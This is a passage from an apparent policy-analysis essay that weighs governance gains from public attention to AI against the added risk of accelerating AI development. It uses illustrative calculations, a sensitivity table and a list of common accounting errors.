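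People who want AI sooner would subtract its benefits from the harm of getting it a month earlier. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about five million a month. If AI prevented all of those deaths, getting it a month earlier would save as many lives, on average, as lowering the risk of extinction by 0.065 percentage points. For someone who counts only people alive today, the harm from adding 0.1 points of risk a month would then shrink to the equivalent of 0.035 points.

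The value of a month also depends on when it comes, and a single value for *h* averages over these differences. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, so a month just before deployment is worth more than a month today. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that longer timelines give people time to gather resources and understand their situation better.

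Money can also affect how careful companies are. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. But whether it raises or lowers the chance of doom once AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Multiplying months by a fixed risk leaves out money's effect on the risk itself.

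### A worked total

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose that all the governance gains together would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, that the surge of attention caused half of that reduction, and that half of the surge's share lasts until it matters. The benefit of the surge is then 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 percentage points.

On the other side, suppose the acceleration is 6.8 months and each month does 0.1 points of harm. If attention caused a quarter of the acceleration, the harm is 0.17 points and the net benefit is +0.08. If it caused half, the harm is 0.34 points and the net is −0.09. The net is zero when attention's share is about 0.37, which is the 0.25-point benefit divided by the 0.68 points of harm from the full acceleration.

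The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Break-even share of acceleration | Net if the share is 0.25 | Net if the share is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | +0.08 | −0.09 |
| Durability 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| Durability 0.8 | 0.59 | +0.23 | +0.06 |
| Gains worth 0.5 points | 0.18 | −0.04 | −0.21 |
| Gains worth 2 points | 0.74 | +0.33 | +0.16 |
| Acceleration of 3.6 months (algorithms improve regardless) | 0.70 | +0.16 | +0.07 |
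| Acceleration of 19.5 months (compute would have tripled yearly) | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.73 |
| No acceleration | None | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Risk per month 0.035 points | None | +0.19 | +0.13 |
| Risk per month 0.3 points | 0.12 | −0.26 | −0.76 |

Where the table shows no break-even share, the gains would outweigh the acceleration even if attention had caused all of it. The result depends most on the baseline for compute and the risk per month, which are also among the least certain inputs. Whether a particular law will last matters less, unless that law makes up most of the gains.

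Yampolskiy and LeCun's disagreement about how dangerous AI is may affect the sign of the net benefit less than expected. Someone who thinks AI is three times as dangerous may well triple both the risk that good rules remove and the risk that each month adds. The net benefit then becomes +0.24 or −0.26, but the break-even share stays at 0.37. The two would get different signs only if they disagreed about how much risk good rules remove relative to the risk each month adds.

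### Common errors

Five mistakes can change the total a good deal:

- Counting announcements as spending. Adding Stargate's $500 billion to what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 would create about four and a half extra months of acceleration, from a plan that runs for four years. This error shows when the total is far above what companies report in their accounts.
- Counting an item twice. The same safety framework can appear once as a result of Seoul and again as a result of SB 53, and the same chips can appear under both their owner and the company that rents them. To check, delete one entry and ask what would be missing from the world. It is also wrong to multiply by *s* if the baseline for compute already leaves out only the attention being judged, because that counts the share twice and makes the cost too small.
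- Charging attention with trends that predate it. An account that blames the surge for all $730 billion of planned spending, instead of the $310 billion above trend, has no baseline. The October 2022 chip controls are a similar warning sign, as is the whole EU AI Act among the gains.
- Treating a law's text as its effect. The sign is an entry that lists duties and maximum fines but nothing that a company did differently. More than 30 developers still had no summary of their training content a year after the EU began to require one.
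- Leaving out gains that pay only in a later crisis. CAISI might have looked nearly worthless in 2025, a year before the White House needed it. The error shows as a zero for an institution that hasn't yet had its emergency. The entry should be the chance of a crisis multiplied by the risk that the institution would remove in one.

Attributable shares can correctly add up to more than 1. SB 53 needed both public attention and a senator willing to write it, and if either had been absent, most of the law would be missing. Large individual effects on investment are also more plausible than they look. As a commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* explained, a hundred independent influences could each move yearly investment up or down by $10 billion, yet their combined effect would typically be only $100 billion because most of them cancel out.

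### What a single number leaves out

The example's one-point gain from governance could come from ten modest rules that each remove a tenth of a point. It could also come from one testing institute with a 5% chance of stopping a model that would otherwise have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. These cases count equally in the formula. But the institute will probably never stop anything, and a government that reviewed it after five uneventful years might close it as a waste of money.

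Acceleration can have the same kind of long tail. One of the commenters on ChatGPT's release thought there was a small chance that it had made a huge difference to the race between companies. If that estimate is right, most of the expected harm comes from an unlikely possibility, and evidence about the usual effect of extra investment is little help in estimating it.

The two sides of the formula also affect each other. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028. If the first really dangerous model would have arrived in April 2028, an acceleration of 6.8 months would move it to September 2027, before the audits begin. The audits would do nothing about that model, even if the law lasts for decades.
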